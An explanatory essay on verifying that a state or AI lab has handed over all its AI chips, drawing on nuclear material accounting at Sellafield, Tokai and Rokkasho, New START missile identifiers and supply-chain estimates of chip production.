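# Accounting for AI chips when a state or lab hands over its compute

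## What has to be counted when compute changes hands?

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips that companies buy by the hundred thousand. In a handover of compute, one party transfers control of a stock of these chips to another. The declaring party, a state or an AI lab, lists its chips and gives them up. The receiving party, which might be another state or an international body, takes control and has to work out whether it received all of them. National-scale handovers have so far only been proposed, but AI companies already face parts of the problem because they rent, lease and sublet chips to one another in very large quantities.

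### From chips to data centers

An AI chip is a processor built for training a model (fitting it to data) or for running a finished one. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, such as the H100. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon's are called Trainium. Training a leading model takes many chips. Several go into a server, a single computer with its own memory and network connections. Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight. Servers are stacked in a rack, a cabinet with shared power and cooling. In some newer products the rack has replaced the server as the basic unit. Nvidia's NVL72, for example, wires 72 GPUs together so closely that they work almost as one machine. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked to work on one task, and it may span several buildings. A data center is the building or campus that houses the chips, and it may hold more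 than one cluster.

A plain count of chips is a poor measure of what they can do, since one model may be several times as fast as another. The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), the capacity of one Nvidia H100. The research group Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second on paper (8-bit arithmetic is a coarse, fast kind that suits AI work) and divides it by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion. For a mixed stock the total is

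$$C = \sum_i n_i \, \frac{r_i}{1979}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of chips of model $i$ and $r_i$ is that model's rated speed in trillions of operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299, comes to about 0.66 H100e, and Nvidia's GB200 to about 2.5.

Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) can change the total substantially. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, including H100s, H200s and GB200s, but doesn't give the proportions. An H200 has the same rating as an H100, so the site could hold from about 220,000 to well over 500,000 H100e, depending on the mix. The mix of chips also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, raised its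 shipments by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips, while the compute in them doubled to 2 million H100e.

H100e is a nominal figure, and real output also depends on memory, networking and software. It also combines different chip models into one total, which is a problem in a handover. If the list showed 253 H100s but the site held 100 GB200s, the totals would match even though the list was false. Chips therefore have to be counted one by one, or at least model by model. H100e can then be used to tell the receiving party how much computing power a shortfall represents.

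### Who might hand chips to whom

In the most ambitious version, states place their chips under some shared authority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China gather existing chips into monitored facilities. The 2026 scenario AI 2040: Plan A, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, would send all chips, new and old, to data centers that the two countries audit together. For counting purposes, chips have been handed over once someone else controls physical access to them, even if a company still owns them, as it could under either plan.

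A government might also take over a lab. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out in its criticism of Plan A that American labs and data centers are private property, that Congress controls legislation and appropriations, and that the courts rule on property claims. A president who promised the country's chips to an international body would first have to obtain them from the companies. The chips would then change hands twice, from company to state and from state to international body, and the state's list would omit any chips the companies had left off theirs, perhaps without the state knowing.

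The smallest case is a lab that passes its AI chips to a new custodian through a sale, merger, bankruptcy or voluntary transfer to a trustee. This involves no treaty, and the courts know how to handle it. But the new custodian, like an international inspector, needs to know whether all the chips are accounted for.

When a state declares its compute, "all of it" needs a definition. It could mean the chips on the state's territory, the chips its companies own anywhere in the world, or the chips its companies use. These totals can differ a good deal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers can rent data center capacity in other jurisdictions to evade checks that rely on tracing shipments. The total for China in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes cloud compute that Chinese companies rent offshore. A state could truthfully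 say it had handed over every chip within its borders while its labs carried on working abroad.

### Owner, operator and user

Much of the compute a lab uses may belong to someone else. The owner of a chip holds title to it. The operator runs the site, controls access and replaces broken hardware. The user is the party whose workloads run on the chip. One company can fill all three roles, but the leading independent labs mostly do not. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026); they rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

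Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a well-documented example because it had to describe its suppliers to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also rents Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, under a contract that gives it all of Colossus 1. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month and that the contract runs to May 2029, though either side can end it on 90 days' notice. The chips changed users in the spring of 2026 but still belong to SpaceX, and they could change users again with three months' notice.

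Anthropic has also begun to lease chips directly and to put them in dedicated buildings that other firms run for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) names Fluidstack as one provider of development and operations. In the computing engineer Glenn Lockwood's reconstruction of the Fluidstack arrangement, a third party develops the land and puts up the building, Fluidstack installs and runs the chips (a step Lockwood marks with a question mark), Anthropic runs its workloads on them, and Google backs Fluidstack's lease in case Fluidstack cannot pay. Elsewhere the landlord is an investment fund. In August 2026, Anthropic, the asset manager Macquarie and the Singaporean investor GIC announced a platform that will build data centers and lease them to Anthropic on long terms (Macquarie, 2026).

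Suppose Anthropic now agreed to hand over all its compute. The serial numbers for Colossus 1 would presumably be in SpaceX's asset records, and those for the Trainium chips in Amazon's. The serial numbers for a Fluidstack site might be with the firm that leased out the chips, or in the operator's maintenance logs. Anthropic might have no list, since a customer who rents capacity has little reason to know which physical chips supply it. OpenAI's public figures also leave the chips unidentified. It has disclosed its fleet in gigawatts of electrical power, 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had to infer the chips from that, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. Anthropic could pass on its rights under the contracts, if the contracts allow that, but the owners would have to agree to hand over the chips themselves.

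If owners and users both declare their chips, the same chips are counted twice, and if each leaves the declaration to the other, they aren't counted at all. A workable rule would probably require the owner to declare each chip and name its user, so that a lab's share could be added up from the owners' lists and compared with the lab's own contracts. Some chips would still be hard to classify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to the labs' models through their own cloud services, and a lab may have no power to use the chips behind those services for anything else. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding these chips could change its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by roughly 10 to 25%, so a declaring party with something to hide would have good reason to leave it unclear whether they count.

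Labs that sit inside a larger company raise the opposite difficulty. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that Google owns an enormous stock of chips, but its lab, Google DeepMind, can't use much of it because Google rents chips to other firms or needs them for other business. Some of those firms are DeepMind's competitors. If a government took over DeepMind and asked for its chips, Google would have to decide which chips in a shared fleet count as DeepMind's.

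The count also has to cover capacity that a lab has reserved but not yet received. According to Global Data Center Hub's reading of the filing, as of June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, compared with $482 million spent on property and equipment in the first half of the year. The leases begin between 2026 and 2028. Many of the chips probably did not exist when Anthropic signed, so an inspector could not have counted them. But a lab that handed over its current chips and kept those contracts would soon have a new fleet. A handover therefore needs a cut-off date and a rule for deliveries that arrive after it.

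### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a lab lists 100,000 chips, all present and with the right serial numbers, but omits 20,000 more in a rented hall abroad, its declaration is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out a sixth of the lab's chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the wider problem of checking AI agreements in much the same way. One part is confirming that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the party claims. The other is ruling out undeclared uses, which includes checking that nobody is hiding data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The paper covers what the chips do as well as where they are, but the search for hidden sites is the same whether the receiving party cares about use or location.

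Correctness is easier to check than completeness because the inspector starts with a list of chips and where to find them. The declaring party could block access, but Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate could be presumed to indicate a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. To check completeness, the inspector has to look for chips that are not on the list. She cannot ask to see a building she has never heard of, so the declaring party never has to refuse her. Checking more of the list does not help, since a chip missing from the list cannot turn up in a sample drawn from it. Finding one undeclared cluster would prove the declaration incomplete, but she could not prove it complete by searching any number of warehouses and finding them empty.

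The difficulty of accounting for chips depends on the size of the smallest cluster that matters. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would allow no more than 16 H100e in one place outside monitored facilities, which is two standard H100 servers or six GB200s. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for months. A facility that size needs a large power supply and staff. Two servers fit in a cupboard, and it is difficult to see how anyone could guarantee that none are hidden in a large country. A claim that every chip has been counted therefore means little unless it states the smallest cluster it covers.

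Neither property concerns what the chips compute. A full and honest count is compatible with any use, from weather forecasting to a training run that the parties have banned. Finding out how the chips are used is a separate field of research. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes cryptographic commitments to all the information that enters and leaves a data center, so that nobody can change the record afterwards without being detected. Tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors are simpler, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that they cannot verify what is being computed inside. A count of chips also does not cover copies of the models, which can leave on a disk while every chip stays in its rack.

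The receiving party has two lines of evidence about the hardware. The first is a comparison of records with a physical count. The receiving party takes the opening stock, adds receipts and subtracts removals to get the book inventory, which is what should be there. It then compares this with the physical inventory, which is what inspectors find on site. How much the comparison reveals depends on whose records are used. If the party handing over its compute never recorded a purchase, its own books won't reveal that those chips are missing. Outside records can partly check for such omissions. If the manufacturer's records show 120,000 chips shipped and inspectors find 100,000, the receiving party knows that 20,000 are missing, even if nobody knows where they are.

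The other line of evidence comes from searching independently for what the declaration omits, using satellite images, power data, suppliers' records and people willing to talk. This could work because large-scale AI needs bulky, power-hungry hardware, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Baker and colleagues, however, class satellite images and open-source information as supplements that are less robust than their main methods. A search also tends to fail in the opposite way to an audit, since searchers may find a suspicious building but not know how many chips are inside. The two are therefore most useful together, because searchers can use a gap of 20,000 chips in the records to estimate how big a site to look for, and accountants can follow up an unexplained building by requesting the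 relevant invoices.

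## How does nuclear accounting find missing material, and what carries over to chips?

The comparison of a book inventory with a physical one comes from nuclear safeguards, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check whether states have turned civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors made their first field inspection in 1962 and have since seen most of the ways a stock can fail to match its records. The agency defines its terms in the *Safeguards Glossary*, whose latest edition is IAEA (2022). The method is similar to a financial audit, except that inspectors in many plants can't count the stock because it is a liquid or a powder.

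### The material balance

Nuclear accounting begins by defining material balance areas. These are spaces for which the operator can determine how much material crosses the boundary in each transfer, and how much is inside whenever someone takes stock. An area can be a building, a store or one part of a plant. Small areas make a loss easier to locate. THORP, a plant at Sellafield in England, dissolved used reactor fuel to recover its plutonium and uranium. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) lists separate areas there for storing the fuel, dissolving it, separating the chemicals and making each of the two oxide powders. A state can also group many small holdings into one catch-all area. A chip ledger would probably need a similar catch-all for stray servers, such as one in a university basement.

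The calculation covers the period between two stocktakes. The difference between the book inventory and what staff measure at the second of them is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\mathrm{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

Here $P_B$ is the opening stock, $X$ the receipts and other increases, $Y$ the shipments and other decreases, and $P_E$ the closing stock. Suppose a plant opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and finds 190 kg at the end. The books show 250 kg, so the MUF is 60 kg. A negative MUF means that staff found more than the books show.

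Besides shipments, $Y$ includes plutonium lost to radioactive decay and plutonium that plants discard in their waste. An operator who wants to hide a theft can falsify these entries to reduce the MUF. In the example, a false discard of 60 kg would close the gap. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries that could serve this purpose if nobody verifies them.

Inspectors therefore compare the ledger with shipping papers and laboratory records, and they measure some of the material themselves. When material moves between two areas, they also get a cross-check without extra work, because the sender and the receiver each record an amount. The gap between these amounts is called the shipper/receiver difference. If the sender records 100 kg for a drum of uranium oxide and the receiver measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg.

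Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence. Some seals are single-use devices with unique markings, while others run a loop (of optical fibre, for example) through the closure and log every opening electronically. If the seal is intact and the recordings show nothing odd, an inspector can rely on the last measurement instead of repeating it. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, because someone may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. The inspector measures the contents again to find out whether anything is missing.

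### What size of loss matters, and how soon

To judge how much missing material is dangerous, inspectors use the IAEA's significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

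Inspectors also have to detect missing material early enough for other states to react. The IAEA estimates how long a state with everything else prepared would need to turn each material into weapon parts. The estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months for plutonium in used fuel. The corresponding detection goals are one month for a significant quantity of separated plutonium, three months if it is in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

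Chips have no agreed significant quantity or detection time. The cap of 16 H100e that Scher and colleagues drafted for unmonitored sites could serve as a significant quantity. Baker and colleagues worry about thousands of chips running for months, which would give a much larger quantity and a rough detection time. Choosing between these quantities means deciding which AI work is dangerous. Accountants can't settle that, but the choice determines how accurate their records have to be. Eight kilograms is 0.1% of the plutonium that passes through a very large plant in a year, so detecting the loss of 16 H100e from a fleet of one million, or 0.0016%, would require much more accurate records.

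### Why a bulk plant almost never balances

To find out how much plutonium is in a tank of solution, staff weigh the tank, analyse a sample and multiply. Each step adds some error. Random errors tend to cancel out when staff repeat the measurement, but systematic errors, such as those from a scale that always reads slightly high, do not. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its material balance, compared with 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant and 25% at a separate waste store.

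Some material also stays in the plant uncounted because powder clings to equipment and works its way into cracks and pores. Operators call this holdup, and it can grow for years. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes a French fuel plant at Cadarache. When the plant closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in its gloveboxes (sealed cabinets for handling dangerous material). By October 2009, clean-up crews had collected 22 kg and thought the total might reach 39 kg.

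Even the figure for receipts may be an estimate. Fuel arrived at THORP as solid assemblies, and its first book value was calculated from reactor records. Nobody could measure the plutonium until the plant had dissolved the fuel.

The IAEA therefore expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be non-zero at any plant that handles material in bulk, and inspectors have to judge whether the MUF is larger than measurement error can explain.

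### The smallest loss that accounting can detect

Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to take 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. At that scale, a 1% uncertainty comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, according to Shirley Johnson, who formerly led the IAEA's safeguards project at the plant and is quoted by Kuperman and colleagues.

If the 80 kg is the standard error of the MUF, written $\sigma$, and nothing is missing, measurement errors alone will scatter the MUF around zero in roughly a bell curve. The inspector wants an alarm level that the MUF will exceed only 5% of the time through these errors alone. Five percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its centre, so the alarm level is 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg.

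Now suppose that someone has taken an amount $L$. The curve keeps its width but its centre moves up to $L$. For a 95% chance of an alarm, only 5% of the curve may fall below 132 kg, so $L$ must lie another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level:

$$L = 1.645\,\sigma + 1.645\,\sigma = 3.29\,\sigma \approx 263 \text{ kg}$$

That is about 33 significant quantities. Smaller losses might still set off the alarm, but the odds are poor:

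| Plutonium missing | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The theft of one bomb's worth of plutonium barely raises the chance of an alarm above the false-alarm rate. The 60 kg gap in the earlier example wouldn't set off the alarm either. A thief who understands this can take a modest amount without falsifying any records, because the resulting MUF would look like ordinary error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF.

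Lyman traces the 3.29 formula to a standard that the agency once used and has apparently dropped. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT applied it to Rokkasho and got 246 kg, which implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg. Allowing fewer false alarms raises the detectable loss. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, which the glossary gives as an example of a suitable rate, it is about 318 kg.

More frequent stocktakes should make smaller losses detectable, because less material passes through between them. If the error stayed at 1% of throughput, a weekly balance would cover about 154 kg and could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. Miller likewise found that weekly stocktakes could catch the abrupt loss of one significant quantity. But a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, as Kuperman and colleagues point out. Instruments can instead estimate the contents of equipment while it runs, but one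 such system at Rokkasho had a total uncertainty of 6%. Weekly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms a year, and operators who hear many false alarms start to ignore them.

### Tokai: plutonium stuck in the plant

In 1988 a Japanese company, PNC, started up a plant at Tokai that made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Its operators soon noticed plutonium sticking in the gloveboxes. With help from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, PNC built a system to measure this stuck plutonium, known as holdup, without taking the equipment apart. But the system's imprecision contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15%.

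By 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. Holdup might have explained all of it, but 15% of 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes and measure what was inside. PNC refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public. PNC then shut the plant down, recovered plutonium from the old gloveboxes and replaced them, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure, it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. The detection goal was one month. Kuperman and colleagues note that PNC did not claim to have brought the MUF below 8 kg.

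In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the older reprocessing plant at Tokai had, since 1977, measured 206 kg less plutonium than the calculated content of the fuel shipped to it. In April the government cut the figure to 59 kg, saying that 106 kg had gone out with liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed on the fuel's metal cladding, and 29 kg had decayed into americium. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the science ministry blamed a computational error and ruled out any removal. The IAEA had already said it remained confident that nobody had diverted material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

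The explanation may well be right. The remaining 59 kg is less than 1% of what the reprocessing plant had processed, which is within the usual uncertainty. But the evidence that the gap shrank is much weaker there than at the fuel plant. PNC closed most of the fuel plant's gap by recovering plutonium that anyone could weigh, whereas the ministry closed most of the reprocessing plant's gap by revising the records. Lyman doubts that anyone could have derived such precise figures for cladding and liquid waste, which are hard to measure.

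### THORP: a real loss that looked like a paperwork error

At THORP, the material really had left its tanks. A pipe feeding one of the two tanks where staff measured the dissolved fuel began to crack, probably in July 2004, and the break got much worse in January 2005. Highly radioactive liquid leaked onto the floor of a sealed cell that nobody entered.

Staff should have noticed the leak within days, but the level gauge in the cell had stuck, and an August 2004 sample containing uranium never reached the people who could have acted on it. Investigators cited in the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) concluded that the operators' failure to monitor such indicators had made the leak worse.

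The accountants noticed the problem first, but late. Nuclear Engineering International reports the sequence from the operator's inquiry. THORP processed fuel in batches called campaigns, and the shipper/receiver difference for a campaign normally stayed within 0.45% either way. Around August 2004 one campaign showed 0.59%, which seemed too small to matter. On 17 March 2005 another showed 3%. An independent check confirmed it, but staff assumed there was a mistake in a complicated calculation, and the plant kept running. In mid-April the final result for the first campaign was 3.9%, and a third campaign showed 9%. Managers ordered a camera inspection, which found the liquid on 20 April.

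Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, put the leak at 83,000 litres, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. (Earlier estimates were 19 tonnes and 190 kg.) All of it was still inside the cell, and by June the operator had pumped it back into tanks, which firmly settled the discrepancy. But the leak had gone on for at least eight months, and by the end about twenty significant quantities of plutonium were on the floor.

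According to Burrows and colleagues, the accounting contributed to the leak. The tank hung from the ceiling so that staff could weigh it precisely. From 1996 they stirred its contents harder and for longer to see whether this would make their measurements of plutonium and uranium more accurate. The stirring made the tank swing, and the pipe eventually broke from metal fatigue.

### Chips are items

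In most reactors and fuel stores, nuclear material stays in discrete units such as fuel assemblies, which inspectors count and identify one by one. The IAEA calls such a place an item facility. The statistics of the bulk plant don't apply there. MUF should be zero, and any other value points to a problem that someone has to investigate. Chips belong in the same class as fuel assemblies, because they don't leave residue in equipment as bulk material can, and two careful people who count the same rack should get the same number.

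Suppose a data center starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 12,000, sends away 2,000 and counts 59,940 at the end. According to its records, it should have 60,000, so 60 are missing. The number is the same as the number of kilograms in the plutonium example, but measurement error can't explain the missing chips. If they are H100s, the shortfall is nearly four times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

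Chips also have serial numbers, which grams of plutonium do not. Let $B$ be the set of serial numbers on the books and $P$ the set found on site. Then

$$\mathrm{MUF} = |B \setminus P| - |P \setminus B|$$

where the first term counts chips that are listed but absent, and the second counts chips that are present but unlisted. If 60 chips have gone and 60 strangers have taken their places, the MUF is zero and the total looks perfect. The two lists would still expose the swap. In a chip handover the lists therefore matter more than the MUF, and the receiving party can ask about each missing chip individually.

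A discrepancy can have an innocent cause. Someone may have mistyped a serial number, so that one chip appears to be missing and another appears to be unlisted. A chip may have failed and gone back to the supplier, or be on a truck between two sites. These are errors in the records or delays in updating them, so more precise instruments would not reduce them. If one record in a thousand is wrong, a fleet of a million chips has a thousand discrepancies. Unlike measurement errors, though, they can be resolved individually, with enough time and paperwork.

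Staff at THORP blamed the paperwork for a discrepancy and were wrong. In a chip inventory, paperwork usually would be to blame, so auditors would get used to dismissing discrepancies and could overlook a real theft among hundreds of similar-looking mistakes.

A dishonest chip operator could also use several of the methods that the IAEA expects from a diverter. It could leave a purchase out of its receipts, bring in chips from another site for the day of the inspection, or replace a recorded item with a dummy. A state might do this last with a fuel assembly, and a chip operator could do it by putting cheaper boards inside a server case, so inspectors have to examine at least a sample of the hardware as well as the labels. The easiest method may be to adjust the records so that material unaccounted for (MUF) looks small, for example by writing off missing chips as failures. An inspector can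 calculate losses from radioactive decay, but a statement that 60 chips burned out and went to a shredder is only a claim, so removals from a chip ledger need evidence at least as good as the evidence for receipts.

Seals and cameras should work better for chips than for plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues explain that the many pipes, valves and tanks in a reprocessing plant make much of it impossible to seal or film. A data hall is easier to monitor because equipment enters and leaves through doors. But technicians keep opening racks to replace failed parts, so a seal on every rack would be a nuisance, and inspectors would do better to watch the exits and the cage where spare parts are kept.

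### Where chips differ from plutonium

Detectors at a doorway can register nuclear material on its way out, neutron counters can measure plutonium in a closed container, and traces wiped from a wall can reveal nuclear work that ended long before. Chips emit no radiation, so someone could carry one past such a detector in a rucksack. Once the chips are gone, an empty hall shows only that somebody once had plenty of power and cooling there. Chips draw electricity and give off heat while running in a cluster, but not while stored in a crate.

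Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a gap that began in 1977 was still worth investigating in 2003. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones replace them, so an old discrepancy becomes less important with time. But this turnover also means that a large share of the stock leaves the records every few years, and removals are the easiest entries to fake.

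Chips come in many models, whereas the IAEA's table of significant quantities has only a handful of entries. A chip ledger can reduce this difficulty by recording both the count of each model and a total in H100e, much as nuclear accountants already record both the total weight of enriched uranium and the weight of the isotopes that matter for a bomb.

The spread of civilian users is harder to deal with. Nuclear material has civilian uses too, but Kuperman and colleagues counted only about 25 operating plants in the world that enriched uranium, separated plutonium or made fuel from it. Banks, universities, hospitals and cloud companies own or rent AI chips for purposes unrelated to frontier AI. The IAEA and its European counterpart put a permanent team at THORP, but an inspectorate could hardly do that at every site where these organizations keep chips.

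### Missiles with serial numbers

Arms control offers a closer model. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that was in force from 2011 until February 2026, limited the long-range missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. Each side gave every such missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier of letters and numbers. The two governments exchanged full lists twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Each could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year, where its inspectors could check the identifiers against the list.

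If inspectors found a missile at the wrong base, or one whose number had never been reported, they had a discrepancy without needing statistics. They also didn't have to inspect everything, because a side that moved a missile without reporting it could not know which base the other side would visit next. Even a few inspections could therefore reveal a false entry anywhere on the list.

*Comprehensive nuclear material accounting* (Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher, 2014) proposes a worldwide system of unique item identifiers, daily book inventories at every plant and sealed containers that can report their own condition. The goal is "positive inventory control", which means that authorities can say at any time where all the material is and in what form. Nuclear accounting is far from that goal today, and the paper estimates that the uncertainty in the world's stocks amounts to many thousands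 of weapons' worth. Chips leave the factory as separate objects, so a chip registry could have this kind of control from the start.

New START is still an imperfect guide. Each side had hundreds of missiles and bombers to track, all large and hard to hide, while a large AI company has hundreds of thousands of chips, each roughly the size of a paperback. The treaty's lists had no identifiers for warheads, which are much smaller than missiles, and inspectors could count only those mounted on a missile they had selected. Identifiers also couldn't reveal a missile that was never listed. To guard against unlisted missiles, each side relied on satellites and on the difficulty of building and testing a long-range missile in secret.

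The treaty also shows how quickly such a system can stop working. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so American inspectors could no longer read the identifiers that were still on the missiles. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligent AI would eventually need something like the IAEA. Critics of the comparison say that an agency could account for every chip and still miss the dangerous models it was set up to control. They argue that a bomb needs fissile material, which is scarce, hard to make and has few uses. Training a dangerous model takes chips, but the same chips have many harmless uses, and once the model is trained it is a file that anyone can copy.

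The history of nuclear safeguards also supports the critics. The IAEA's full inspections apply to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, accept safeguards through voluntary offers and can withdraw material from them. An "IAEA for AI" would have to ask the United States and China, the leading AI powers, to accept more than they have ever accepted for uranium. Siegel and colleagues describe a proposal by American scientists and diplomats after the Second World War to put all nuclear technology under international management. They judge that the plan was technically feasible but politically unacceptable. Friedman makes much the same complaint about Plan A, that its supporters mistake what inspectors could see for what governments would agree to.

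Commercial secrecy complicates inspections even in cooperative states. In 2004, IAEA inspectors found large parts of Brazil's Resende enrichment plant hidden behind walls and coverings because Brazil wanted to protect its designs. The two sides reached an agreement later that year. AI companies also guard the layout of their clusters, and they could give the same reason for limiting what inspectors see.

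The IAEA doesn't meet its own detection goals. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that safeguards cannot give timely warning of the loss of one bomb's worth of material from large plants, even in Japan, which has cooperated and paid for advanced equipment. If safeguards fail there, they seem a questionable model for chip accounting.

Supporters of borrowing from nuclear accounting can reply that its methods do not depend on a particular institution. Under New START, two rival governments exchanged lists and inspected each other without an agency. At THORP, the first warning came from the operator's own safeguards department. A court-appointed trustee who takes over a bankrupt lab's chips could draw boundaries around the sites, compare the count at each one with its records, and match shipping papers against receiving records, all without a treaty.

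This reply answers some of the objections better than others. The failure to meet detection goals comes mostly from measuring liquids and powders, so it is weak evidence about counting objects with serial numbers. The point about copied models is correct, but it only shows that a count doesn't prove AI is under control. A custodian who has been promised 100,000 chips still needs to know whether they have arrived, whatever they were used to compute. The reply does not answer the political objection, because no accounting method can force a state to let inspectors in. The team that designed the safeguards for Rokkasho named full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator as the most important reason for success.

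A balance also cannot include a plant that nobody has declared. The IAEA faced this problem in the early 1990s, when inspectors found undeclared material and activities in Iraq and elsewhere. In 1993 it began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. For chips, the nearest remedy is to take receipts from the manufacturer's records, so that the book inventory at least includes purchases the state or lab did not list.

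## How many chips should the declaring party have?

The receiving party can use the records of TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia to estimate how many chips should be on the declaration. If it does this before reading the declaration, it is less likely to adjust the estimate to fit the declared number. Outsiders have so far had to work from published figures, and most of the public estimates come from Epoch AI. With these estimates, the receiving party could detect a declaration that left out half of a country's compute but, at least for China, not one that left out a single very large data center.

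### Counting from the factory

The three main ingredients of an AI chip are processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The factory prints processors on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies. Stacks of HBM beside the dies supply data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory into one unit, usually by a TSMC process called CoWoS. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few suppliers there are. TSMC dominates both packaging and processor dies; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory; and ASML alone builds the lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

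Each ingredient puts a ceiling on the number of chips $N$:

$$N \le \min\left(\frac{W d\, y}{k},\; P\, p\, z,\; \frac{M}{m}\right)$$

Here $W$ is the number of processor wafers, $d$ the number of dies per wafer, $y$ the yield (the fraction of dies that work) and $k$ the number of dies per chip. $P$ is the number of packaging wafers, $p$ the number of chips per packaging wafer and $z$ the packaging yield. $M$ is the total supply of HBM and $m$ the amount per chip.

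Wafer counts give the loosest upper limit on the number of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's advanced processor dies, but over 90% of its CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value. The rest of the dies went into phones and other products. If a factory secretly switched 1% of the world's advanced die output from phones to AI chips, the supply of AI dies would grow by about a twelfth without changing the wafer total. But the extra dies would need memory and packaging, which have little spare capacity, so an accountant should probably count memory and packaging first.

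Even an exact memory total doesn't determine the number of chips. An H100 carries 80 GB of HBM and an H200 carries 141 GB, so a million gigabytes is enough for 12,500 H100s or about 7,100 H200s. Since each chip counts as one H100e, an error in the chip count produces the same percentage error in computing power. The count also depends on the assumed yield. If 80% of dies work and the accountant assumes 70%, she will miss one chip in eight.

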